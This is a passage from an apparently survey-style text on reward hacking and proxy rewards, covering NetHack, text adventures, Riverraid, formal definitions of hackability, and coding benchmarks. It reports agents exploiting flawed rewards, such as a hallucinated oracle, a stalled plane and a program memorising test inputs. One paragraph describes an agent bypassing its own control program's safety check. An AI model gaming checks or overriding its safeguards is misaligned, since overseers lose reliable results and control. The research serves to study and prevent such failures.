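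Waiting is partly sound play, because a weak hero who goes deeper is likely to die. But the score also pays for the waiting itself. By the arithmetic above, reaching experience level 8 through kills is worth about ten times as much as reaching dungeon level 11, and almost as much as AutoAscend's median game. The score therefore gave designers a good reason to prepare the hero and only a weak one to send it down afterwards. (AutoAscend did more than the score required. It could solve the Sokoban puzzle levels, for example, and obtain the sword Excalibur.)

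Hambro and colleagues conclude that many teams optimised the score "at the expense of progressing into the dungeon". It is harder to say whether this was reward hacking, which requires real success to fall. No entrant ascended, so the contest could not show that any team gave up a chance of winning by pursuing points.

### The same score, opposite habits

Agents that learned from the score by trial and error behaved differently from AutoAscend. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on changes in the score and found that it descended into the dungeon greedily, attracted by the gold and the reward for each new level, with little regard for the danger. A beginner can find a staircase long before it can win many fights, so the agent probably learned to earn points for depth first, whereas AutoAscend's designers already knew what a strong hero could earn.

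The main subject of *Motif* is a different reward, which comes from a language model's opinions. NetHack displays a short message on 10–20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." Klissarov and colleagues showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, which chose the better one or neither. They then trained a reward model on the choices, much as Ibarz and colleagues had done with clips of Atari games. If the model gives a message the value $r_\phi$, the agent receives

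$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{r_\phi(\text{message})}{N(\text{message})^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ counts how often the message has appeared in the current game. The agent receives nothing for messages whose value is below a threshold. The division makes it less profitable to repeat the same event. With $\beta = 1$, for example, seeing a message ten times earns only 2.9 times as much as seeing it once.

An agent trained only on this reward killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and lived longer than the agent trained on the score. It also scored higher, even though it was never rewarded for points. Training on both rewards raised the score further. The combined agent died sooner than the one trained on messages alone, but it went deeper into the dungeon and collected more gold.

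The message reward is a form of partial credit because it rewards events that usually lead to progress. Klissarov and colleagues liken it to a value function. Using a value function as a reward caused problems in Montezuma's Revenge, but in NetHack the message reward helped the agent play better, at least until they combined it with a reward for one specific goal.

### Finding the oracle without looking for it

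The goal was to find the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth dungeon level. The environment gave a reward only for finding her, worth 50 points. Agents trained on this reward alone made no progress, and nobody had reported progress without human demonstrations. When Klissarov and colleagues added the message reward, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games.

But the agent almost never left the first level. It learned to survive there for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold, then killed it and ate the corpse. This made the hero hallucinate and see other monsters in false shapes. The agent then approached a monster without attacking it, although the monster might attack, and waited for it to look like the oracle. The environment declared the task complete because it checked only whether a nearby character *looked* like the oracle.

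Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, meaning that two rewards lead to good behaviour separately but to bad behaviour together. The oracle reward fits this definition poorly, because it was flawed from the start and had led to no useful behaviour on its own. The message reward taught the agent to survive long enough to exploit that flaw, so the case also fits the observation by Krakovna and colleagues that a better agent may find an exploit that a poorer one misses. Unlike in most cases so far, where the agent collected partial credit instead of reaching the goal, here partial credit gave the agent the skill to exploit the reward for the goal itself.

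The success rate hid the problem because it counted hallucinated oracles as real ones. Checking the hero's dungeon level would have exposed it immediately. In a corrected version of the task that accepted the oracle only when the hero was not hallucinating, the agent still performed well but succeeded less often.

The shortcut also disappeared when Klissarov and colleagues reworded Llama 2's prompt without changing its meaning much. The new wording altered some of the model's choices between messages, which changed the reward. The agent trained on this reward went down the dungeon to look for the oracle. The two prompts had led to similar results on the ordinary score task, so a test on that task would not have revealed the difference in behavior on this one.

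### Progress estimated from human games

In *BALROG*, a set of game-based tests for language models, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) replaced the NetHack score rather than adjusting it. They argue that the score does not reflect real progress, because people win with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million. Their measure, *progression*, is based on records of human games.

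For each game, they noted the deepest dungeon level the player reached, the highest experience level, and whether the player ascended. From this they estimated the probability that a person who reached a given dungeon level would go on to win, and did the same for each experience level. They set the starting levels to 0% and ascension to 100%. If an agent's deepest dungeon level is $d$ and its highest experience level is $x$, it receives the higher of the two estimates:

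$$\text{progression} = \max\big(p_{\text{dungeon}}(d),\; p_{\text{experience}}(x)\big)$$

Suppose the records contain 10,000 human games with 50 wins, and that 2,000 players reached level 5 and 500 reached level 10. The numbers are invented, but the calculation is the same for real ones:

$$p_{\text{dungeon}}(5) = \frac{50}{2000} = 2.5\%, \qquad p_{\text{dungeon}}(10) = \frac{50}{500} = 10\%$$

Both fractions have the same numerator, because every winner passes through both levels on the way to the bottom. The denominator is smaller at the deeper level because other players have dropped out. The credit for depth rises as a result, and it rises fastest across the levels where the most players drop out.

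When Paglieri and colleagues tested language models on NetHack in 2024, the best average progression was only 1.57%, by OpenAI's o1-preview. The best single game reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. Models often died from eating rotten food or ended the game by leaving the dungeon through its entrance, although many could correctly explain the danger when asked.

### Credit for a dive

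A human player at level 10 has usually survived the levels above by becoming stronger. An agent that rushes down the stairs gets the same credit without becoming stronger. Suppose that 100 of the 500 players who reached level 10 in the example had rushed there and none of them won. The other 400 then account for all 50 wins, so their chance of winning was 12.5%. An agent that rushes to level 10 receives 10% credit, though its real chance of winning is close to zero.

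Taking the higher of the two estimates adds to the problem, because it hides the 0% that a diving hero still at experience level 1 would score for experience. Taking the lower estimate would give the diver nothing, but also give nothing to a careful player who had become strong without leaving the first dungeon level. A more direct remedy would be to estimate the chance of winning from both levels together. That would require enough human games with each combination of levels, and few people reach dungeon level 10 at experience level 1.

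*Agent Plasticity* (2026), which studies how agents improve with experience, describes such a dive in a game by Claude Opus 5.5. The hero dug down to dungeon level 11 while still at experience level 1. With 3 of the hero's 18 hit points left, the agent bypassed a check in its own control program that refuses risky prayers, and the hero prayed for help and died. The score was 576, including 500 points for depth. At a later checkpoint, the agent waited until a prayer was safe, recovered fully and played on, scoring 25,822. The dive was a poor game by score, but progression would give it the full human credit for level 11.

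This weakness in the measure doesn't prove that agents have learned to exploit it. An agent that never receives progression as a reward can't learn from that score directly, but its instructions may still encourage diving. BALROG's prompt tells the model to look for the stairs down and get as far as possible. The instructions in *PRO-LONG* (2026), a study of memory in language agents, tell the agent to descend "when prepared" and that survival, experience and equipment matter as well as depth.

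A few dives can also distort an average. *AutoMem* (2026), another study of memory, measures progression over BALROG's default of five NetHack games. If one of those games ended in a dive that scored 10%, as in the invented example, it would add 2 percentage points to the average, more than o1-preview's result.

### Checkpoints in text adventures

Hambro and colleagues had suggested a different replacement for the score, a list of achievements on the way to ascension. *TextQuests*, by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), does something similar for 25 text adventures that the company Infocom published in the 1980s. In these games, the player types short commands to explore a story and solve its puzzles. Infocom designed the scoring to reward exploration and cleverness and to encourage replaying, so a player can finish a game without earning all the points.

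Phan and colleagues marked the puzzles and events needed to finish each game as checkpoints. An agent's *game progress* is the highest percentage of these checkpoints that it has completed at any time, and its overall result is the average over the 25 games. Agents can return to any earlier step, and using the highest percentage means that going back to try another approach doesn't lower their game progress.

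In the detective games *The Witness*, which has as many as 30 endings, and *Moonmist*, a player can complete every checkpoint without getting the maximum score. An agent that collected the remaining points would raise its score without getting closer to finishing the game. Even along an ideal route through a game, the score tracks progress less closely than the checkpoints do.

Checkpoints are harder to collect by accident than dungeon levels, because each one marks something the player must accomplish. Completing them still does not guarantee that the player can finish the game. Phan and colleagues mention that an agent can reach a state where it can no longer win, and the checkpoints it has already completed still count. The agent can repair the mistake by returning to an earlier step, but only if it notices the mistake.

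The results can be compared with the games the models finished. Each model had up to 500 steps per game, with or without the official hint booklets.

| Model, with hints | Average progress | Games finished, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68.0% | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 61.4% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60.5% | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.5% | 0 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 29.8% | 1 |

The two columns mostly agree, but Qwen 3 Thinking finished a game and GPT-4.1 did not, even though GPT-4.1 made more progress on average. With so few finished games, a difference of one can easily be luck. Without the hints, average progress ranged from 4.8% to 37.8%, but no model finished any game, so counting only finished games would have given every model the same score.

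### Two NetHack rankings in 2026

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) reports both score and progression for 14 language models playing NetHack. The models played with single keystrokes, with a library of 78 ready-made skills such as exploring a level or fighting a monster, or with both. Most played 64 games under each condition. The table shows some of the models that used only skills.

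| Model | Average score | Progression | Average deepest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,279 | 4.64% | 5.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 569 | 3.21% | 4.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 529 | 3.41% | 4.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 448 | 2.88% | 4.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 63 | 0.89% | 1.8 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 54 | 1.05% | 1.9 |

Score and progression rank the 14 models in the same order except for two pairs of neighbours, both in the table: Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.5-27B, and Gemma3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B. The differences within each pair could be chance. The rank correlation is about 0.99, where 1 would mean identical orders. When the models used single keystrokes, Qwen-3.5-27B ranked second by score but fourth by progression, and the other models stayed in the same relative order.

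The close agreement between the measures is less impressive because both rise when a hero goes deeper, kills monsters and gains experience. Both rankings could be wrong in the same way, so neither can show whether the models are getting closer to ascending. The measures would probably disagree on a game like Claude Opus 5.5's dive, which went almost twice as deep as GPT-5 did on average but earned less than half the score.

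Some models also earned progression while barely descending. Gemma-4-31B, playing with single keystrokes, hardly ever left the first dungeon level and had an average depth of 1.05. Its progression was still 1.45%, higher than the 1.26% of Gemma3-27B, which used skills and reached level 2.1 on average. Gemma-4-31B's credit must have come almost entirely from experience. Progression takes the higher of the two estimates, so a hero can earn it by only preparing or only descending, although a player normally has to do both to ascend.

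Cupiał and colleagues also trained two small models on changes in the score, which shows what happened to progression when an agent tried to maximise the score. The table gives the results for Qwen-3.5-4B.

| Controls | | Score | Progression | Deepest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single keystrokes | Before training | 36 | 0.29% | 1.2 |
| | After training | 335 | 1.94% | 1.5 |
| Skills | Before training | 216 | 1.49% | 2.5 |
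| | After training | 675 | 4.36% | 5.5 |

Training the model on the score also raised its progression, both with single keystrokes and with skills. With single keystrokes, its score rose ninefold but it barely went deeper, which suggests that it mainly learned to fight near the start. With skills, which include one for going downstairs, it went down three more levels. The easiest way to earn points depended on what the agent could already do, as it had for AutoAscend and the agents in *Motif*.

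All these results come from the beginning of the game. Even the best trained model in the study, which had first learned from a stronger model's games, averaged a score of 1,016 and a progression of 5.25%. An agent could improve greatly on both measures and still be far from an ascension. A high correlation between them among weak players also may not hold for an agent strong enough to exploit the difference.

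Stronger agents can now complete the game. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ascended on its third attempt, as a dwarven Valkyrie, after 37,140 turns. The model wrote its own software for playing and could consult outside information, including the game's source code. In November, *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) reported further ascensions at the software company Antithesis. For agents this strong, researchers can return to the first criterion of the 2021 contest, the number of wins, and also count how many attempts each win took.

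## Riverraid: changed reward weights, stronger agents and when a proxy can be trusted

In NetHack, agents trained on the same score developed different habits depending on what they could already do. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) had earlier tested the effect of ability directly in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They gave agents flawed rewards, made the agents stronger in several ways, and measured whether success on the true objective rose or fell. One test case was Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and scores points by destroying enemies.

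### Two flawed rewards for a plane

In the first Riverraid experiment, the true reward favoured staying alive as long as possible and flying smoothly. The proxy included the same two goals but penalised rough flying too lightly.

An invented example shows when a wrong weight matters. Suppose the true reward is 1 point for each frame the plane survives, minus 2 points for each sudden turn, and the proxy subtracts only 0.5 points per sudden turn.

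| Pilot | Frames survived | Sudden turns | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1,000 | 100 | 800 | 950 |
| Twitchy | 1,300 | 400 | 500 | 1,100 |

The twitchy pilot makes 300 more turns than the other pilot and gets 300 more frames, so the proxy ranks the two wrongly only if it subtracts less than 1 point per turn. A penalty of 1.5 would also be the wrong size, but it would still rank the pilots correctly. A penalty of 0.5 ranks them wrongly, but this does no harm if the agent is too clumsy to fly like the twitchy pilot.

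When Pan and colleagues trained an agent on their proxy, both rewards rose at first. With more training, the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward fell.

Their second proxy rewarded a "pacifist run", in which the plane survives as long as possible and shoots as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Although this proxy looks worse than the first, agents with larger networks did better on both rewards. They steered more skilfully, shot less, survived much longer and earned points for passing checkpoints. Some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running. The stationary plane survived without shooting, so it earned a high proxy reward.

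### Nine proxies and three kinds of error

In the other three environments, the agent drove some of the cars in simulated road traffic, set the strictness of social distancing during a simulated COVID outbreak, or gave insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes to control blood glucose. Across the four environments, Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies with three kinds of error. A proxy can give the right things the wrong weights, as in the first Riverraid experiment. It can measure the wrong concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. Or it can have the wrong scope, such as measuring speed only on highways, which pushes congestion onto local streets.

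| Kind of error | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Neither Riverraid proxy is among the five, although longer training with the first proxy lowered the true reward. The count is apparently based only on network size.

The clearest abrupt fall in true reward came from a motorway junction, where the proxy was average speed and the true objective included short commutes. Small networks let their car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size kept the car stopped on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the people in the stopped car never finished their commute. Pan and colleagues call such an abrupt change a *phase transition*, and a designer who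 had tested only small networks would have had no warning of it.

They mainly measured ability by network size, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also checked the result in three other ways, each in a single environment. Longer training lowered the true reward in Riverraid, as described above. Finer control over a car's acceleration lowered it in traffic, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly.

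Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of a policy. It was negative only when average speed was the proxy for commuting time, and reward hacking also occurred where the correlation was strongly positive. The correlation was lower for fully trained agents than for agents at the very start of training, so a check before training would have overestimated it.

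### A proxy that no policy can exploit

If a good correlation is not enough, what would be? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, answered with the strictest possible standard. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The two are *hackable* within a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

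$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when one is better under the true reward, but it never ranks the worse one higher.

A proxy with the wrong weights can pass this test. In one of their examples, a robot decides which of three rooms to clean. The attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, but the proxy gives 1 for each room. Any two rooms are worth more than any single room under both rewards, so the proxy never reverses a ranking. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy fails, because cleaning the kitchen alone is better than cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, but the proxy gives more reward for the two rooms.

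This tolerance disappears when a policy can choose its moves with any probabilities it likes. To see why, let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the number of times that policy $\pi$ can expect to make move $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The return is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

The reward function fixes the value of each visit, and the policy affects the return only through its visit frequencies. We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies. Each reward function then has a direction in which its return rises fastest.

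Stochastic policies fill a solid region, so an agent at a point inside it can move slightly in any direction. Let the unit vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the directions of two reward functions, with an angle $\theta$ between them. Moving in the direction $u_1 - u_2$ changes the first return at a rate of $1 - \cos\theta$ and the second at a rate of $\cos\theta - 1$. Unless the angle is zero, the first return rises and the second falls, so the pair is hackable.

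Only two kinds of reward pair avoid this problem. In the first, both rewards rank all policies identically, as with potential-based shaping, which shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. In the second, one of the rewards gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues prove this for every game with finitely many states and moves. The result still holds if policies that earn a low proxy reward are excluded, or if only nearly deterministic policies are allowed, because each of these smaller sets still contains a solid region of the policy space.

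A finite set of policies is different, because there are gaps between the points. A designer can turn the direction of the true reward gradually until two policies tie for the first time, and stop there. The result is a proxy that differs from the true reward but reverses nothing. Skalse and colleagues prove that such proxies always exist for finite sets, which include the set of all policies that never choose at random. (Their theorem asks for only two policies with different visit frequencies. In fact two are not enough if the true reward prefers one of them, since a tie between them would leave the proxy with no preferences at all.)

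### Three channels

Suppose a plane reaches a fork in the river and picks one of three channels, after which the game ends.

| Channel | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 10 |
| Middle | 6 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 |

If the agent has to commit to one channel, there are three policies and the proxy is unhackable. It gives the middle and right channels the same score even though the middle is better, but it never scores a worse channel above a better one.

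The same proxy becomes hackable once the agent can randomize its choice. Because the agent makes only one decision, the visit frequencies are the probabilities of choosing each of the three channels. An agent that always takes the middle has a true return of 6 and a proxy return of 0. One that goes left 10% of the time and right 90% of the time gets 1 on both measures. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy return by 1 and lowers the true return by 5.

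But an agent that trained on this proxy until it could improve no further would always go left, which is also the best policy under the true reward. Under the definition, any switch that goes wrong is enough to disqualify a proxy, whether or not training would ever make that switch.

Skalse and colleagues accept this objection and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also treats the two rewards alike, so it counts policies that earn little from the proxy and a great deal from the true reward. In their example, a dishwashing reward would undervalue solving climate change, but this isn't a concern because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do that. Under this definition, nearly every partial credit is hackable, including the tile credit that made Roussel's model better at Wordle. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but a designer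 can't use it to decide which proxies to avoid.

Whether hacking happens can depend on the policy that training starts from. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies the same definition to successive points in a training run, using an imperfect checker that accepts some wrong answers. All three starting policies already produced some of these wrong answers. With one, acceptance rose and correctness fell throughout training. With another, correctness began to fall only later. With the third, acceptance and correctness both rose for as long as the experiment ran.

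### Comparison with a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition closer to how designers work. A designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind, such as the way people drive, and picks a proxy that correlates with the true objective under that behaviour. They call this behaviour the base policy, or reference policy, and require the proxy and true rewards to have a positive correlation $r$ over the moves it makes. An agent that optimises the proxy is hacking if its true return is lower than the reference policy's, since the designer would have done better to keep the reference policy.

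*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, and the fork in the river shows the difference. If the reference policy takes each channel a third of the time, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.80. The policy that maximises the proxy earns 10, compared with 5.33 for the reference policy, so the proxy is not hackable under this definition.

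The definition leads to a lower bound on the true reward. Let $\pi_0$ be the reference policy and $\pi$ any policy that makes only moves the reference policy sometimes makes. Write $D_{\text{true}}$ for the change in average true reward per move when $\pi$ replaces $\pi_0$, and $D_{\text{proxy}}$ for the change in average proxy reward. Each change is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

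$$D_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{D_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

The bound takes the improvement in proxy reward and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\pi_0}$ are the two policies' visit frequencies as shares of all moves, the distance is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\left(\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)} - 1\right)$$

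The penalty grows with this distance, and it shrinks as the correlation approaches 1.

The bound fails to protect anyone if we add a bug like the one in Riverraid to the example. The plane can now also stall at the fork, which earns a proxy reward of 20 and a true reward of 0. The reference policy stalls in 1% of games and takes each channel in 33%.

| | Without the bug | With the bug |
|---|---|---|
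| Correlation under the reference policy | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Policy that maximises the proxy | Always left | Always stall |
| Distance $\chi^2$ | 2 | 99 |
| Change in true reward, by the bound | At least +2.9 | At least −21.6 |
| Actual change in true reward | +4.7 | −5.3 |

The bug ruins the proxy but barely lowers the correlation, because the reference policy rarely stalls. The difference does show in the distance. A figure of −21.6 means only that the bound no longer guarantees anything. It does not predict a loss, and no loss in this game could be that large.

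The bound suggests training agents to maximise the proxy reward minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This penalty differs in two ways from the KL penalty used in language-model training. First, KL divergence grows much more slowly as a policy concentrates on rare moves. With the bug, the KL divergence is 4.6 for the policy that always stalls, compared with 1.1 for always going left without the bug. Second, the usual KL penalty compares the two policies' choices in each state but not how often they reach that state. In the glucose simulation, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at every step stayed close to the reference policy by that measure, yet the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range.

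Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in the traffic, COVID and glucose simulations and in a small gridworld, where a robot waters tomatoes but can earn extra proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler. Visit frequencies are hard to calculate in large environments, so they trained a second network to estimate how much these frequencies differed between the two policies. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better) for the best penalty of each kind.

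| Training | Traffic (thousands) | COVID | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, penalty on choices | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, penalty on visits | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agents did far worse than the reference policy everywhere. Agents trained with a penalty on visits beat the reference policy in all four environments, while a penalty on choices made almost no difference in COVID and glucose. The penalty on visits recovered about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose, but only about 21% in COVID. In a fifth test, with chatbots, the two kinds of penalty are the same, and $\chi^2$ did slightly better than KL.

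These results are for the best penalty strengths, which Laidlaw and colleagues identified using the true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess the strength. The theory recommends one, but calculating it requires the correlation $r$, and so at least some measurements of the true reward under the reference policy.

In the glucose simulation, too, whether health or cost is the proxy depends on what the designer wants. Pan and colleagues made low expected costs for the patient the true objective and used health risk as the proxy. Larger networks gave more insulin, which lowered the risk but raised the cost. Laidlaw and colleagues roughly swapped the two. Their true objective was health, their proxy prioritized saving money on insulin, and agents hacked it as they had hacked the proxy in the earlier version.

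Distance from a trusted policy is less useful for detecting hacking than for preventing it. Pan and colleagues tried to spot bad policies by comparing each policy's choices with those of a small, trusted network. Every detector performed near or below chance on at least one of five tasks. Roussel had a similar difficulty with Wordle, where the most improved player was also far from the reference policy.

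### Stopping before the true reward falls

In the first Riverraid experiment, the agent would have done better if training had ended sooner. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop training. They first generated thousands of small games with random pairs of true and proxy rewards, and optimised the proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of these experiments, the true return rose and then fell. Because they drew the rewards at random, this figure doesn't measure how often a designer's own partial credit would fail.

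They explain this using the region of visit frequencies again. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, an agent that starts inside the region and heads straight in the proxy's direction raises both returns. Eventually it reaches an edge, for example because the probability of some move has fallen to zero. It then has to follow the edge, which may lower the true return.

Suppose the designer knows that the true reward is at most an angle $\theta$ from the proxy. If the agent's path has bent by an angle $\varphi$ from the proxy's direction, the true reward could be as much as $\varphi + \theta$ from the path. Once that exceeds 90°, the next step might lower the true return. The designer can't see the true reward but can see how fast the proxy return is rising, so the rule is to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

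$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}} - F^{\pi_i}\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert$$

The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of change in visit frequencies, and $\lVert R_1\rVert$ is the maximum possible value of that gain, reached when the visit frequencies change in the proxy's direction. The agent stops when the gain per unit falls below half of this maximum if $\theta = 30°$, or below 17% of it if $\theta = 10°$.

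The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as *any* true reward within the angle could suffer. The designer must also supply $\theta$, which means estimating the distance between the proxy and a true reward that nobody has written down, and the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too small.

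Deciding when to stop is simpler if the true reward can change direction only once. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) considers systems with a single setting for how strongly they favour outputs with a high proxy reward. It proves that, under mild conditions, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once as the setting increases. A designer who can measure the true reward and sees it begin to fall therefore gains nothing by increasing the setting further. In training, by contrast, the true return can fall with each new edge.

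### Do stronger agents hack more?

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents improved. Later results on language models are mixed. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked a flawed evaluator at a rate of only 8% by the end of training, while models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from three families, reached 45–50%. This looks like a size threshold, but its position must depend on how hard the exploit is to find, since a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to rock back and forth on an arrow in the gridworld boat race.

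Larger models may also improve at the real task while exploiting the proxy just as much. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions. A weak grading model checked their answers against lists of criteria, and a separate panel of graders served as the reference. All three models ended with similar scores from the weak grader, and the larger ones scored higher with the panel. But during training, the weak grader gave credit for more and more criteria that the panel rejected, and this share grew at a similar rate for all three sizes. Overtraining did little harm, since picking the model with the best training score gave up only between 0.45% and 1.81% of the best reference score.

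Among finished models, the stronger ones sometimes hack less. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests. Hidden tests then combined the same features in realistic ways. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models but never zero, and giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close it.

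Zhao and colleagues use this gap as their measure of reward hacking, but it also captures ordinary programming failures. A model that builds each feature honestly but fails to make them work together shows a gap, as does an agent that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs. Stronger models may therefore do better partly because they are better programmers.

*EvilGenie* (2025), another set of programming problems, reports that more capable Anthropic reasoning models hacked less. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at a higher rate on ambiguous problems, but there were only nine of these. The paper found no significant trend over time and could not rule out that hacking had merely moved to harder tasks.

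The text games with planted exploits show no clear pattern either. The averages that Roth and colleagues published for 12 models give a correlation of about +0.33 between hack rate and hack-free win rate. Without Gemma-4-31B, which won least often and rarely hacked, the correlation drops to +0.08.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how well the proxy rewards honest success. In *SpecBench*, a program that really works passes every visible test, so a capable model has no need to cheat. At the motorway junction, blocking the slip road earned more proxy reward than merging well, so an agent that got better at maximising the proxy was bound to end up blocking it. In the pacifist run in Riverraid, most agents earned a high proxy reward by flying well, as in *SpecBench*, but those that found the bug could earn more by exploiting it, as at the junction. The language models also had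 a description of what the designer wanted, which the networks in Riverraid lacked.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider the extreme case of an agent capable enough to find the policy with the highest proxy reward in a complex world. They note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, but argue that reward hacking would stop being benign in a sufficiently capable agent if the reward depended only on outcomes. Like Laidlaw and colleagues, they judge the agent against a baseline. Their baseline is the best policy that uses no information about the world or the designer's wishes. A robot following this policy falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold no higher than this baseline.

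Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. This minimum is roughly the number of bits needed to single out an acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives the agent needs because most outcomes are out of reach. They suggest that the minimum could be millions or billions of terabytes.

That figure depends heavily on how rare acceptable outcomes are. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, an agent with an arbitrary goal would score about 0.01, and no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The theorem then requires about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, far less than the data developers use to train reward models. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar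 outcomes, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

A second theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, supports limiting how hard an agent optimises. For any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy containing that much information and a limited strength of optimisation with which the agent beats the uninformed baseline, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The theorem does not identify that strength.

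## Hungry-Thirsty and Lunar Lander: choosing reward weights and checking them

Pan and colleagues chose their flawed weights on purpose. A designer who wants good weights has to find them and then check them, preferably before training an agent on them. Researchers have studied both tasks in two small games. In Hungry-Thirsty, an agent searches a grid for food and water, and the reward consists of four numbers. In Lunar Lander, the agent lands a spacecraft between two flags, and the reward has eight weights.

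### A better reward than the true objective

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) uses Hungry-Thirsty to argue that an agent can do better on the true objective if it trains on a different reward. The grid has 36 squares and some walls, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating removes hunger for one turn. Drinking removes thirst, which then returns with 10% probability on each turn. A thirsty agent can't eat. The true objective is the number of turns on which the agent is not hungry, so water matters only because it makes eating possible.

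The obvious reward is 1 for every turn without hunger and 0 for every other turn. Singh and colleagues compared it with thousands of alternatives, 3,240 rewards in all, each giving a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. The agents used Q-learning and lived for 75,000 turns. This was the best reward:

| State | Reward per turn |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
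| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 0.5 |

The obvious reward did very poorly, but perhaps for a reason unrelated to water. The agents' value estimates started near zero. If hunger earns a small negative reward, moves the agent has tried soon look worse than untried ones, so it explores. The obvious reward has no negative values, so it lacks this effect.

A fairer comparison is with the best reward that ignores thirst, chosen from all possible pairs of values for hungry and fed. Many rewards beat that one too, and all of them penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, the gap between the first two rows of the table, and performance fell quickly when the penalty was smaller or larger. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but they rewarded this so much that the agent ate less.

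Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward for an agent as

$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h_r)\big]$$

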